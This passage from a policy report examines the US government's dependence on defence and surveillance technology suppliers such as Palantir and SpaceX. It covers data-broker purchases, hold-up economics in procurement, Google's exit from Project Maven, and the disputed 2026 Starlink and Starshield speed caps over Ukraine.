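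*Chatrie*, however, concerned data that police had compelled a company to produce. The law firm ZwillGen notes in *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) that the Court left important questions to lower courts, and Resch found no ruling that directly decides whether buying data is a search. The decision makes the government's position harder to defend, but it hasn't made purchases unlawful.

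In July 2025 Google changed its system to keep location histories on users' phones, and it says it can no longer answer warrants like the one in *Chatrie*. The change protects users from compelled disclosure by Google, but it does not stop other apps on the same phone from collecting location data.

### The bills in Congress

Congress could require a warrant without waiting for the courts. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have barred agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The Senate never voted on it.

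The current proposal is the *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, which Wyden, a Democrat, introduced in March with another Democrat and two Republicans. According to a summary from Rep. Lofgren's office, it would renew Section 702 for four years, require a warrant to look at Americans' messages collected under that section, and ban the government from buying Americans' data from brokers. Its House sponsors also come from both parties. In a statement from his office, one of them, the Republican Warren Davidson, calls the purchases a way for the government "to spy on citizens".

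The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee, but neither chamber had passed it by early December 2026, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January. Supporters of Section 702 want to renew it before then by adding it to the annual defence bill. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) quotes Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, predicting "a very different 702" if the vote waits for the Congress elected in November. More than 25 civil society groups oppose using the defence bill and have asked Congress to close the data broker gap. Wyden told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that he had never felt so close to real reform. A quick renewal would probably also hurt the campaign against data purchases, because the expiry of Section 702 gives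 reformers leverage over the intelligence agencies.

### The companies' reply

Palantir says that it does not collect or sell personal data. Its customers own the data and decide who may see it, and the software enforces their decisions and logs what each user does. The company says this makes abuse easier to prevent and detect than it was when officials passed spreadsheets around.

Controls of this kind can restrict an agency's staff when Congress and the courts are watching. The FBI's searches for Americans in the Section 702 data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, as the bureau tightened its approval rules and Congress wrote them into law. The fall does not prove that the remaining searches were justified.

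ICE's use of Palantir's ELITE app is a less encouraging test. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) draws on interviews with five ICE officials in different parts of the country, who said that deportation officers were still working without completed background checks. One officer, who joined while the agency was expanding rapidly, said new recruits could open the app before they had full clearance. DHS had not published the privacy assessment that the law requires, and neither it nor Palantir answered Loftus's questions. If these accounts are right, Palantir's controls may have worked as designed, because ICE decided who got access.

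Logs of searches can expose misuse only if someone reads them. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general told the Senate of 12 cases since 2003 in which staff had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance systems, several to look up partners or former partners. Some cases came to light only because the employees admitted it.

Permissions and logs do not stop an agency from misusing data as a matter of policy. Court filings described by Tang allege that officers used a Palantir-built case system to compile files on people who had observed ICE operations. If supervisors approved that, the software would record it as normal work. Palantir could still decline a contract, and that is a stronger check than anything in its software. In November 2026 its chief executive, Alex Karp, said he agreed with President Trump that the immigration crackdown had gone too far, according to Raw Story's *CEO who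 powered ICE's technology now says Trump's deportations went too far* (2026). By then ICE had committed $86.3 million to its current order with the company, which runs for another six months.

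## Dependence: when a supplier cannot be replaced

An agency depends on a supplier when it could not replace it in the time that matters. That may be a few days during an air campaign, a year or two for a satellite awaiting launch, and decades for a fighter aircraft. Palantir could turn down ICE's work, for example, but that would matter to the government only if nobody else could do it soon enough.

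A buyer can use a supplier heavily, or choose only one, without depending on it. The government buys many of its Microsoft licences through Dell, but another reseller could take over Dell's part of that business fairly quickly. When the Army picked Anduril for its command network, it could have chosen Lockheed Martin's rival version instead.

A locked-in buyer has an alternative but would pay heavily to switch, as the Pentagon would if it moved its databases from Microsoft's cloud to Amazon's. Lock-in becomes dependence when switching would take longer than the buyer can wait.

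A supplier that cannot be replaced can cause harm without meaning to. In the summer of 2025, a worldwide Starlink outage left unmanned Navy boats drifting at sea during tests.

### The hold-up problem

The economist Oliver Williamson explained how a buyer that could choose among many suppliers can become dependent on one. Before it signs a contract, the buyer can make several bidders compete. Afterwards it fits its vehicles with the winner's antennas, for example, and trains its staff to use them. These investments are worth little with any other supplier. Williamson called this change the "fundamental transformation" in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985).

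It would do no harm if the contract settled every question in advance, but no contract can. When something unexpected comes up, the supplier can ask for more money, knowing what it would cost the buyer to leave. Economists call this hold-up. A buyer that cares only about money will stay as long as

P ≤ A + S

where P is what the present supplier charges over a given period, A is what the best alternative would charge over the same period, and S is the one-off cost of switching.

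Suppose the Army rents 1,000 satellite terminals at $1,000 a month each, or $12 million a year. A rival offers the same price, but switching would require a one-off $12 million for new antennas, refitted vehicles and retraining. Over one year, switching would cost $24 million in total, so the present supplier could double its price before the Army would save money by leaving. Over four years, switching would cost $60 million, or $1,250 a month for each terminal, so the supplier could raise its price by only 25 percent. A buyer that plans several years ahead is therefore harder to overcharge than one that considers only this year's budget.

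If no rival exists, the sum on the right-hand side disappears, and the price is limited only by what the service is worth to the buyer. In a war, that can be many times the usual price.

The supplier may also depend on the government. A yard that builds only submarines has docks and skills of little use to anyone but the Navy, so the Navy can press it for lower prices.

### The price of a drone's connection

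LUCAS is a cheap American attack drone that explodes on its target. Its maker, SpektreWorks, copied it from Iran's Shahed. Some carry a satellite terminal that lets an operator track and redirect them. US forces first used them in combat on 28 February 2026, the opening day of the war with Iran.

Reuters' *Pentagon spars with SpaceX over Starlink price hike* (2026) reported in May that SpaceX executives had asked the Pentagon for more money within weeks of the first strikes. The military was paying about $5,000 per terminal for a service that the executives said was worth closer to $25,000. According to the article, SpaceX argued that the LUCAS drones belonged in its aircraft subscription, not a cheaper one for use on land. Pentagon officials replied that the aircraft rate was a monthly fee, whereas each drone used the connection for minutes or hours. But they were stepping up the strikes,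 and they agreed to pay.

A drone that destroys itself never reaches a second month, so the military in effect pays the monthly fee once per drone, as TWZ's *Cost To Link LUCAS Kamikaze Drones To Starlink Highlights Pentagon’s Ever-Growing Dependence* points out. Reuters says the increase almost doubled the cost of each drone, which it puts at about $30,000. That is true only if one compares a drone connected at the new rate with a drone that has no connection. If the $30,000 excludes the old fee, the cost of a connected drone rose from $35,000 to $55,000, or 57 percent. If it includes the old fee, the rise is 67 percent, and with TWZ's price of $35,000 for the drone it is 50 percent. That is a large increase for a weapon whose main attraction is its low cost, though the drone is still far cheaper than a Tomahawk cruise missile, which costs $2 million or more.

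Both sides disputed the report. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, wrote that its claims were "simply not based in reality", but did not say which were wrong or give another price. Musk said that the Pentagon was not at fault and that "the company did it". According to Gizmodo, he meant that SpektreWorks had used Starlink instead of Starshield, which would explain a higher bill. Reuters had spoken to five people familiar with the matter and had seen Pentagon documents, so the price rise probably happened much as it described. Its account of how officials felt about the rise relies only on anonymous sources.

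If the price did rise, the case fits Williamson's description fairly well. The military had built the terminals into its drones before the war, no other company offered a comparable service, and the two sides disagreed about a use that neither subscription clearly covered. SpaceX may have been applying an existing price list. That would make the demand less opportunistic, but it would not have given the Pentagon any more choice. TWZ notes that outsiders do not know what SpaceX would have done if the Pentagon had refused.

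The Pentagon had ways to use fewer terminals, but not immediately. A drone aimed at fixed coordinates can fly without one. A few drones with terminals could also pass messages to the rest of a swarm. Connecting ten drones with a terminal each cost $50,000 at the old rate and $250,000 at the new one, but if two of them served the other eight, the cost at the new rate would be $50,000. That arrangement needs software that the military was still adding to LUCAS in May. Officials reopened the price with SpaceX during a ceasefire in April, when they could wait more easily, but Reuters did not report the outcome.

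SpaceX also had reason not to press too hard. According to Jeans, the Pentagon was considering more than 3,500 further Starshield subscriptions, 100 of them at the aircraft rate. If the others cost $5,000 a month, the order would be worth about $234 million a year, while the higher rate on 1,000 attack drones would bring in an extra $20 million.

Reuters reported another price dispute, over a plan to give Iranians mobile phone service directly from Starlink satellites. SpaceX proposed charging up to $500 million to start the service and $100 million a month to run it, which alarmed defence officials. The price was high and SpaceX was the only likely seller, but this was not hold-up, because the Pentagon had built nothing around the service and could decline it.

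### SpaceX retires the Falcon 9

SpaceX's plans for the Falcon 9 raise the risk that a supplier will drop a product because it has a better use for its factories and launch pads. A supplier that raises its price, by contrast, still wants the customer's business.

SpaceX has not formally announced the Falcon 9's retirement. *Coming to terms with the end of the Falcon 9* (Foust, 2026) reported from an industry conference in Paris that executives now found it effectively impossible to buy the rocket for a commercial mission. *A New Era for Space Launch?* (Dominik, 2026) says that the company takes no bookings beyond the end of 2028 and expects the last flight in the early 2030s. SpaceX wants to move to Starship, a much larger rocket designed to have both stages reused. Both rockets need the same launch sites, and SpaceX hopes to launch Starship hundreds of times from Florida alone.

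The government could take some comfort from SpaceX's prospectus, which listed national security satellites and NASA crews among the missions that the Falcon 9 would keep flying. The Space Force expects its latest order, for 18 launches, to be complete by the end of 2027. But when it recently tried to book three more missions, SpaceX declined them and no other company offered to take them, according to two people familiar with the missions who spoke to Politico. Raw Story's *Pentagon blindsided as Musk's SpaceX disrupts military satellite program* (2026) summarised their account. Two of the three missions belonged to the Space Development Agency, which is building a network of hundreds of small military satellites. The refusals are consistent with the prospectus if SpaceX means to honour the launches it has sold but avoid selling many more.

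Brigadier General Eric Zarybnisky, who oversees launch purchases, told Politico that he was not worried about being able to fly any mission. He did not deny the refusals, and he acknowledged problems to work through while new providers started flying. An unnamed former Space Force official said that the service was "freaking out a little bit".

Nobody has reported that SpaceX asked the government for anything in return. The hold-up inequality is therefore of little use here, because there is no new price to compare with the cost of leaving. Customers have about two years to find another rocket or redesign their satellites for Starship. Starship's first version releases satellites through a slot that suits SpaceX's own flat designs, and many military satellites would not fit through it.

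### What could take over, and when

The Space Force has long paid two launch companies so that one can cover for the other. This worked when Vulcan, the new rocket from United Launch Alliance (ULA), was late. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Space Force moved two GPS satellites from Vulcan to the Falcon 9 to clear a backlog. The Space Force now needs a substitute for the Falcon 9, and neither of the American rockets that could fill that role is ready.

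| Alternative | State in autumn 2026 | When it might help |
|---|---|---|
| Vulcan (ULA) | Booster problems kept it grounded for much of the year; ULA was preparing two launches in October | Soon, if those launches succeed |
| New Glenn (Blue Origin) | One exploded in May on the company's only Florida launch pad | 2027 at the earliest, and the Space Force must also certify it |
| Starship (SpaceX) | 14 launches, one of which put satellites into orbit | No firm date for a version that takes ordinary satellites |
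| Amazon Leo, a satellite internet network | Far fewer satellites than Starlink | Towards the end of the decade |

Even if Starship were ready, it would not reduce dependence on SpaceX, because SpaceX builds it. The other three entries are linked. Amazon's American licence required the company to launch half of its roughly 3,200 satellites by July 2026. In January Amazon asked regulators for two more years, citing a shortage of rockets among other reasons. It had booked many of its launches on Vulcan and New Glenn, so the grounding of those two rockets holds back both the main rival to the Falcon 9 and the main American rival to Starlink.

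The Pentagon told TWZ that it was working on options with other operators of low-orbit satellites. *Space Force Awards Space Data Network Contracts to Five Satellite Manufacturers* (Holmes, 2026) presents the August awards to Amazon and four other companies as a step towards a system with many suppliers. But those awards pay only for connecting to a network whose backbone SpaceX is building. In September the Space Force gave SpaceX "architectural design authority" over that backbone, according to the headline of SatNews' *Space Force Grants SpaceX Architectural Design Authority* (2026). The five companies could become alternatives to SpaceX if the government controls the technical standard for connecting to the network and their satellites can carry traffic without SpaceX's, but if SpaceX sets that standard, they will be additions to its system.

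*Officials hedge SpaceX aircraft-tracking satellite bet with three smaller company contracts* (Novelly, 2026) describes the smaller awards for tracking aircraft as a hedge. These awards offer more protection because the Space Force would have other companies' designs to fall back on if SpaceX's satellites failed or became too expensive. The government could also subsidise a rival network or build its own, but either would take years.

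### Shared parts

Two suppliers give less protection than they seem to if both buy from the same small factory. GAO's *Space Supply Chains*, published in November 2026, examined three Space Force programmes, all of which reported risks such as too little capacity to make critical components. The military's move to large groups of small satellites, expected to cost $33 billion over five years, has coincided with a commercial boom that needs the same semiconductors, electronics and raw materials.

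The largest of the three is the Space Development Agency's $15.6 billion network. Agency officials said in April that parts shortages were still delaying launches, so the agency, whose missions SpaceX declined, is short of satellites as well as rockets. A shortage of printed circuit boards has delayed a second programme, for missile-warning satellites in higher orbits.

GAO had planned to study five programmes but left out two because their managers had not looked closely at their supply chains, according to DefenseScoop's *Space industrial base stretched thin amid low-orbit satellite constellation shift, GAO says* (2026). One was the Space Data Network backbone. SpaceX makes many of its own components, which may spare it some of the shortages, but the Space Force signed its agreement with the company before the backbone's managers had looked closely at the supply chain.

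The Air Force set up a service in April to monitor such risks across all its space programmes, but named nobody to run it. The Pentagon and the Air Force accepted GAO's three recommendations, which included giving the service clear leadership. This part of the problem is cheap to fix. A list of shared parts makers would not create a second source, but it would show officials where they need one.

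### Software: cheap to leave, slow to replace

Software needs no factory or launch pad, so in principle a rival can supply it to any number of users at once. But the buyer's own data, its staff and the limits on its rights in the code make it hard to change suppliers.

Maven, Palantir's targeting software, has more than 100,000 users. If each needed three days to learn a replacement, and a day of their time cost $500, retraining them all would cost $150 million, a tenth of the $1.5 billion that the Pentagon wants to spend on widening access to Maven in 2027 alone. Even if rebuilding the data connections cost several times as much, the savings from a moderately cheaper rival could cover the whole expense within a few years, so the financial cost of switching is not alarming by itself.

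The time needed to replace the supplier is the greater difficulty. While a new supplier rebuilt the links and permissions, other companies would have to rebuild the applications they sell to run on Maven. Security officials would then have to approve the result. After Palantir sued in 2016, the Army took about three years to choose the company's software for its intelligence system.

The Pentagon could shorten such a move by running two systems side by side, though that is expensive and unpopular with staff. Instead, it has been closing older systems as Maven takes over their work.

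The commercial licence makes an emergency harder to manage. Unlike a satellite link, a program installed on government computers might keep working for some time after a dispute, but only Palantir could adapt Maven to a new drone or fix a security flaw in it. The Pentagon is therefore locked in to Maven in peacetime and would depend on it in a war that lasted months.

### Whether the older primes were any different

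One could object that this dependence is not new. Laura Taylor-Kale, then the Pentagon's head of industrial policy, told reporters in October 2024 that single sources of supply were a problem "across the industrial base", according to SpaceNews. She meant the whole defence industry, most of which had nothing to do with Silicon Valley.

The F-35 fighter is the strongest example of this dependence. When the Pentagon chose Lockheed Martin to build it in 2001, it did not secure all the technical data its own mechanics would need to maintain the aircraft. The armed services have since relied on contractors for much of the repair work. GAO reported in 2023 that only about 55 percent of the fleet was fit to fly its missions that March, partly because of missing technical data. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, called the failure to secure the data a serious mistake. No rival can offer a substitute,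 and the Pentagon plans to fly the F-35 for several more decades.

Older suppliers have used such positions to raise prices. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general examined 47 spare parts sold by TransDigm, an aircraft parts maker that was often the only source, and found excess profits totalling $16.1 million on 46 of them. Most of the contracts were too small to require the company to certify its costs. TransDigm denied wrongdoing but repaid the money.

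The best general evidence comes from *The Impact of Industry Consolidation on Government Procurement* (2020), in which the economists Rodrigo Carril and Mark Duggan used the defence mergers of the 1990s to measure what happens when the Pentagon has fewer suppliers. The mergers sharply reduced competition for some kinds of equipment but hardly affected it for others, so Carril and Duggan could compare how contracts changed in each. Where the market became more concentrated, the Pentagon awarded more money without competition or after a single bid. It also shifted from fixed-price contracts towards cost-plus contracts, which repay a firm's expenses and add a fee, so the government bears the risk of overruns. However, Carril and Duggan found no significant rise in the cost of large weapon systems.

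They infer that the government kept prices down because it was often the only customer. This supports the objection, since the Pentagon has depended on suppliers for decades without paying much more. But the explanation applies less well to the newer firms. Lockheed Martin does most of its business with the Pentagon and would have few other buyers for a stealth fighter. Clayton Swope of CSIS told Reuters that SpaceX's large commercial market gives it more leverage than traditional contractors have, and that it "certainly has the U.S. government over the barrel". Palantir is somewhere in between, with a large commercial business but also a good deal of government business to lose.

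The government owns its F-35s, so squadrons could fly them for a while on existing spare parts if Lockheed stopped work, whereas a rented satellite link can stop the same day. On the other hand, SpaceX cut the price of military launches by competing for them, and it could face working rivals within a few years. The Pentagon will still rely on Lockheed for the F-35 long after that.

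## Leverage: when a supplier limits how its service is used

Leverage is a supplier's ability to use the government's dependence on it to change what the government does. People worry that SpaceX could do this, whereas few worry that Lockheed Martin will decide where the F-35 may fly. Leverage differs from ordinary influence through lobbying, donations, appointments and advice, which a firm can have without supplying anything the government needs.

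### Two kinds of business power

Political scientists make a similar distinction between instrumental and structural power. A firm exercises instrumental power when it spends money and effort on politics, for example by hiring lobbyists or funding campaigns. Structural power comes from what the firm already controls. Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that governments look after business without being asked, because officials need companies to invest and hire, and know that companies will do less of both if policy hurts them.

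Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson added in *Business Power and Social Policy* (2002) that firms have more of this power when they can leave more easily. A manufacturer could threaten to leave an American state far more easily than the country, so business lost power when the New Deal of the 1930s shifted social policy from the states to Washington. Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke found a similar pattern in the bank rescues of 2008. The US Treasury pushed JPMorgan and other healthy banks into accepting public capital, but HSBC declined to take it from the British government. HSBC earned most of its money outside Britain, whereas the American banks depended on good relations with their home regulators. SpaceX, which earns most of its money outside the government, looks more like HSBC, though it still needs American launch licences and radio frequencies.

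A military supplier has structural power when officials anticipate what it might withhold and adjust their plans before anyone makes a threat. This is hard to prove because there is no threat on record. The best evidence is an official's own account of being careful with a supplier. Colin Kahl, who dealt with Musk over Starlink in 2022 as the Pentagon's policy chief, told The New Yorker that he had thought it important to treat Musk like a diplomat or statesman, given his influence on the issue.

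### The argument in five premises

The fear that dependence gives a firm power over policy rests on an argument with five premises:

1. The government needs the service.
2. It cannot replace the service in the time that matters.
3. The firm can credibly withhold the service, limit it or raise its price.
4. The government would sooner change course than bear that.
5. The government has no equal threat to make in return.

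If all five conditions hold, the firm can shape policy. Starlink meets those on need and replacement in wartime, and Maven would meet them in a long war. The government can also threaten firms. In 2026 the Pentagon treated Anthropic as a supply-chain risk because the company kept limits on the use of its AI models. It still has to be shown that a firm can credibly withhold its service and that the government would give way.

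A supplier can gain leverage without withdrawing completely. Wei and Shu (2026) point out in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, under the heading "withdrawal leverage", that even the possibility of reduced, delayed or more expensive access changes the bargaining. Their paper is conceptual and concerns AI models, but the point matters at least as much for satellites. A threat to narrow a service is easier to believe than a threat to withdraw it, because the supplier can keep charging the customer.

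A restriction does not count as leverage if the government ordered it, because the firm was then carrying out policy, however much harm the restriction did.

### Google leaves Project Maven

Google joined Project Maven as a subcontractor in 2017. Many of its staff learned of the work only the next spring. More than 3,000 signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, arguing that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. Leaked emails showed that executives hoped the work would eventually bring in as much as $250 million a year. But in June 2018 the company told staff that it would not renew the contract, which ran until the following March. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, and for surveillance that violated international norms.

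In October 2018 Google also dropped out of the competition for the JEDI cloud contract. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked some of the required security certifications.

After Google left Project Maven, the Pentagon continued with the other firms already on it. Microsoft and Amazon later took subcontracts, and Palantir's role grew. Maven lost an excellent supplier at an awkward time, but the Pentagon did not change the project's purpose to win Google back.

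The protest had at most a small effect on the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020. The advisory board that drafted them began that work in 2018, soon after the protest, and was then chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's executive chairman. The principles call for human judgement, traceable methods and the ability to switch a system off, but they did not rule out anything Maven was doing.

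The lasting change was in Google's own policy. In 2022 it won a place on the contract that replaced JEDI. In February 2025 it removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its principles, and two of its executives wrote that companies and democratic governments should work together on AI that supports national security. That July the Pentagon gave Google an agreement for advanced AI worth up to $200 million, and in December it chose Gemini as the first model on GenAI.mil, its AI service for staff.

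Google's staff therefore had power over the company, but because other firms could do the work, Google had no power over the Pentagon. The case still supports the premise that a firm can credibly withhold its service, because Google gave up money its executives wanted. Palantir now holds a position in Maven that Google never had, and its departure would hurt the Pentagon far more. It is also much less likely to leave, since its executives have made willingness to serve the military part of what they sell.

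### Starlink in Ukraine, 2022

SpaceX switched on Starlink over Ukraine within hours of a Ukrainian minister's public request on 26 February 2022. The company, private donors, the US aid agency and allied governments supplied the terminals. For more than a year, the Pentagon had no contract of its own for the service.

Two events from that September are often confused. One concerns Kherson, the southern region that Ukrainian troops were trying to retake. Reuters reported in July 2025, citing three people familiar with the order, that Musk had told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas that included Kherson, and that at least 100 terminals lost service. A Ukrainian military official said that troops lost contact with one another and that an attempt to surround a Russian position stalled. One of the three sources said Musk feared Russia would respond to Ukrainian advances with nuclear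 weapons. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not specify what was wrong.

In the other event, Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in Crimea, which Russia had held since 2014, and they lost their connection near the coast. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk originally stated that Musk had secretly ordered engineers to switch off coverage there. Musk replied that SpaceX had never switched it on, and that he had refused an emergency request to extend it because doing so would have made the company complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson accepted the correction. Musk also said that American sanctions on Crimea barred the service without US approval, and that he would have obeyed a presidential order to provide it.

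If Reuters is right about Kherson, Musk cut a working service during an offensive that Washington supported. That would be the clearest evidence that a supplier can withhold service. Crimea is much weaker evidence, because SpaceX declined to extend its coverage there and the US government is not known to have ordered it to do so. Two senators still blurred the two cases in November 2026, when they raised earlier restrictions "near Crimea" in a letter to Musk and cited the Reuters investigation, which is mainly about Kherson.

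Neither event made the United States change its policy on the war. It is less clear whether SpaceX used its leverage to get paid. According to CNN, SpaceX told the Pentagon in September 2022 that it could not keep paying for Starlink in Ukraine indefinitely, and asked for more than $120 million for the rest of the year and nearly $400 million for the following twelve months. Musk then said SpaceX would keep paying anyway. By June 2023 the Pentagon had a contract for the service. Asking the Pentagon to pay was hardly an abuse, but officials were bargaining over a service that Ukraine's army could not do without.

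Concern about Musk's control also helped bring about Starshield, according to a congressional aide quoted in the Associated Press's *Pentagon watchdog tells lawmakers it won't investigate Starlink slowdowns to Ukraine* (2026). The government responded by buying more from SpaceX, on terms that were supposed to give officials control.

### The Starshield restrictions of October and November 2026

The Pentagon pays for the Starshield service that Ukraine uses. Around 13 October 2026, terminals mounted on Ukrainian drones began losing their connection above a certain speed. Ukrainian tests on 14 October put the limit at about 63 miles an hour, while SpaceX reportedly acknowledged a limit of 100 miles an hour. The difference may come from a confusion of units, since 63 miles an hour is about 100 kilometres an hour. From 15 October Ukrainian officials gave the limit as 160 kilometres an hour (100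 miles an hour).

According to *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026), some of Ukraine's most-used drones had been flying at twice that speed. The cap hampered strikes on Russian supply lines up to 125 miles behind the front and left interceptor drones unable to catch Russia's jet-powered attack drones.

The two main accounts of who ordered the cap contradict each other:

- **The White House.** On 15 October Reuters cited two US officials and a Western official, who said that Pentagon leaders had received a message from inside the White House that the service needed to slow down. They did not name the person who decided. The story, which ran as The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), gave a possible motive. President Trump wanted Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries, which he blamed for high energy prices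 before the November elections.
- **Musk.** On 20 October The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk had ordered the slowdown. Its reporters, Ward, Andrews and Dawsey (2026), in *Musk Ordered Starlink Slowdown That Blindsided Ukraine*, relied on US officials and other people familiar with the matter. Both Musk and Trump were angry about the refineries. One source claimed that the two had discussed the restriction beforehand, and two said that they spoke soon after it became public.

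Reuters could not immediately verify the Journal's story (*Musk ordered slowdown of Starlink service used by Ukraine’s military, WSJ reports*, 2026).

Musk and US officials all denied responsibility. Musk wrote on 15 October that the government owned and controlled Starshield systems, so the military and ultimately the president decided any limits. An unnamed senior official said that Trump had made no such request, and Trump told reporters, "It wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon." Defense Secretary Hegseth pointed to Starshield's terms of service (Carter, 2026, *Hegseth points to Starshield 'terms of service' in Ukraine speed cap dispute*). Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied that anyone in the White House had ordered a slowdown. He said that a private commercial contract governed Ukraine's use of the service and its speeds (Reuters, summarised in Ramos, 2026, *Rubio States Starlink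 Access in Ukraine is Musk's Decision*). He also said that he knew of no conversations between Musk and the White House before the order, and that any would be "irrelevant".

President Zelensky announced on 24 October that Starlink was again working at the speeds Ukraine needed. That weekend Musk admitted that SpaceX had slowed the commercial Starlink service because Ukraine was using it for attacks, in breach of its terms. Ukrainian officials denied breaching the terms, and Musk continued to say that the government controlled Starshield.

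Ukrainian units recorded a new cap from 9 November, and Zelensky made it public three days later. SpaceX told Axios, "This is false. There has been no change," and told Ukraine's defence ministry that any problem was technical. On 26 November Zelensky told the BBC that the decision was "technically SpaceX", but that he did not know whose it was politically, according to YAC News' *Militaries' reliance on SpaceX leaves wartime communications in one company's hands* (2026).

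### What each account would prove

In a letter to the White House on 23 October, released by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of Congress from Silicon Valley wrote that either a contractor had made life-and-death decisions about national security by itself or the president had restricted an ally's military communications. They found both possibilities alarming. Only the first would be a case of corporate power, and other explanations are possible.

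| Account | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The White House ordered the cap and SpaceX applied it | The government used SpaceX to put pressure on Ukraine. SpaceX had no leverage over Washington. |
| Musk ordered it and officials found out afterwards | SpaceX can override an American decision to help an ally, at least for a while. |
| Musk and Trump agreed on it | Musk has access to the president, and their wishes coincided. Dependence explains little. |
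| SpaceX enforced terms already in the contract | The Pentagon gave up some control when it signed. |
| The equipment had a fault | Ukraine depends on SpaceX, which everyone knew. |

A fault is the least likely explanation, because faults do not usually begin at one particular speed. According to YAC News, Ukrainian defence ministry sources said that the November cap applied over the front line and Russian-occupied territory but not over land that Ukraine held. That pattern suggests the cap was deliberate, but it does not show who wanted it, since SpaceX could have applied it on its own initiative or on instructions.

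The White House account is plausible partly because there is a precedent. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's Starlink service during talks over access to its minerals. Musk denied this. A senior Ukrainian official said that when Ukrainian officials called Washington for an explanation in October 2026, they were told that the White House had made the decision.

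According to the Journal, SpaceX representatives called the White House during the uproar to seek an agreed message that the company and the administration had coordinated in advance. A company acting on clear orders would not have needed to do this. The two accounts may also be partly compatible. If White House staff passed on Musk's decision to the Pentagon, officials there would have taken it for a White House order, but nobody has confirmed that this happened. The public denials are weak evidence because SpaceX and the administration each benefit if the other is believed to have made the decision.

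Even if Musk acted alone, the episode would prove only part of the argument, that SpaceX can limit a service the Pentagon has paid for. It would not prove that the government would rather change policy than accept the limit, because nobody has reported that Washington altered any policy to get the service back. According to YAC News, which draws on the Journal's reporting, Trump called Musk and asked him to lift the restrictions. If that is right, the company gave way to the president in October, though the November cap makes it hard to say for how long.

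Ukraine also suffered most of the harm, and at the time the White House was itself angry with Ukraine. A cap on American drones during the war with Iran would have been a far better test of what the government will tolerate, but none has been reported. Using such power also has drawbacks for the supplier. After the October slowdown, the Finnish satellite company Iceye announced talks with Nokia and Ukraine's defence ministry on satellite communications that Ukraine would control.

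### What Congress and the inspector general have done

On 15 October nine senators, five Democrats and four Republicans, asked the Pentagon's inspector general, Platte Moring, to investigate the restrictions, including whether any US official had approved them or known of them in advance. Their letter, published with the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Shaheen, Tillis Lead Bipartisan Senators in Calling for Department of Defense Inspector* (2026), also raised reports that American staff in Ukraine had struggled to reach shelter during air raids. The senators treated the failures in threat warnings as a separate problem with an unclear cause, though later retellings have sometimes blamed the speed cap for those failures too.

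Moring, the Pentagon's inspector general, declined to investigate the Starlink disruptions in Ukraine. His office had referred the matter to the Pentagon's policy chief, whose staff replied that it was a contract question for the Air Force and Space Force, according to ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026). Those services manage the contract, so they would be examining their own work. The Associated Press reported concern among lawmakers that even the Pentagon's independent watchdog was reluctant to confront Musk. If so, the reason could be structural power, meaning that officials hold back from confronting a supplier they need. But Musk is also the president's ally, and outsiders would find it hard to distinguish this from caution about offending the president.

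On 13 November Senators Jeanne Shaheen and Chris Coons told Musk to preserve all records concerning the two services in Ukraine. Their letter, published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026), covers the contracts, network logs, software instructions and the names of whoever authorised each change, and gave him until 30 November to answer. The senators asked for the right records, because a log of who changed a setting, and on whose instructions, would settle most of the dispute.

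Jim Himes, who is due to become chairman of the House Intelligence Committee in January 2027, had asked SpaceX for a briefing several times without getting a substantive response. He wrote to Musk on 20 November that he would find it difficult to keep supporting funding for SpaceX's government-owned systems until he got an explanation. Congress can restrict funds until a company meets conditions, but it had not done so, and Himes might lack the votes, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceX faces funding threat over Ukraine satellite dispute* (Mollman, 2026). Musk had written earlier that month that he was "happy to cancel" any contracts the government did not want.

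Some Republicans want answers too. On 6 December Representative Brian Fitzpatrick called for Congress to question Musk and Hegseth together. Mike Turner, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, predicted a vigorous debate over whether the Pentagon should have its own satellite system, saying that only the president should have "a switch". Republican Michael McCaul said that lawmakers still did not know who was responsible (Mollman, 2026, *Elon Musk's influence over military operations faces renewed Republican scrutiny*).

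### Who has the right to set the terms

Suppliers defend usage terms on several grounds. One is that they carry risks the customer does not. A Russian diplomat warned at the United Nations in October 2022 that commercial satellites used in a war could become legitimate targets, and Musk has linked the 2026 restrictions to the danger that Russia would destroy Starlink satellites, according to Interfax-Ukraine. Another is export law. Starlink's published terms describe it as a commercial product not meant for weapons, and say that adapting it for military use could bring it under American arms-export controls. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, said in February 2023 that the company had never intended Ukraine to use Starlink for weapons and had taken steps to stop it from controlling drones. Google's staff argued on moral grounds that a company should be free to refuse work it thinks wrong.

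These reasons justify conditions that a buyer can read before signing, when it can still negotiate or choose another supplier if one exists. They are a weaker defence of a limit imposed without notice during a war. The nine senators wrote that Ukraine's arrangement before October had allowed unlimited speeds.

Whether SpaceX could lawfully impose the cap by itself depends on which product it changed. On the commercial Starlink service, the company has a good case for enforcing its own terms. Musk's claim that the government owns and controls Starshield systems fits the satellites the Pentagon and the National Reconnaissance Office have bought outright. But Ukraine's drones were using a government-bought service that ran over the commercial constellation. Himes (2026) argued that this arrangement "in no way" authorised SpaceX to change the service unilaterally.

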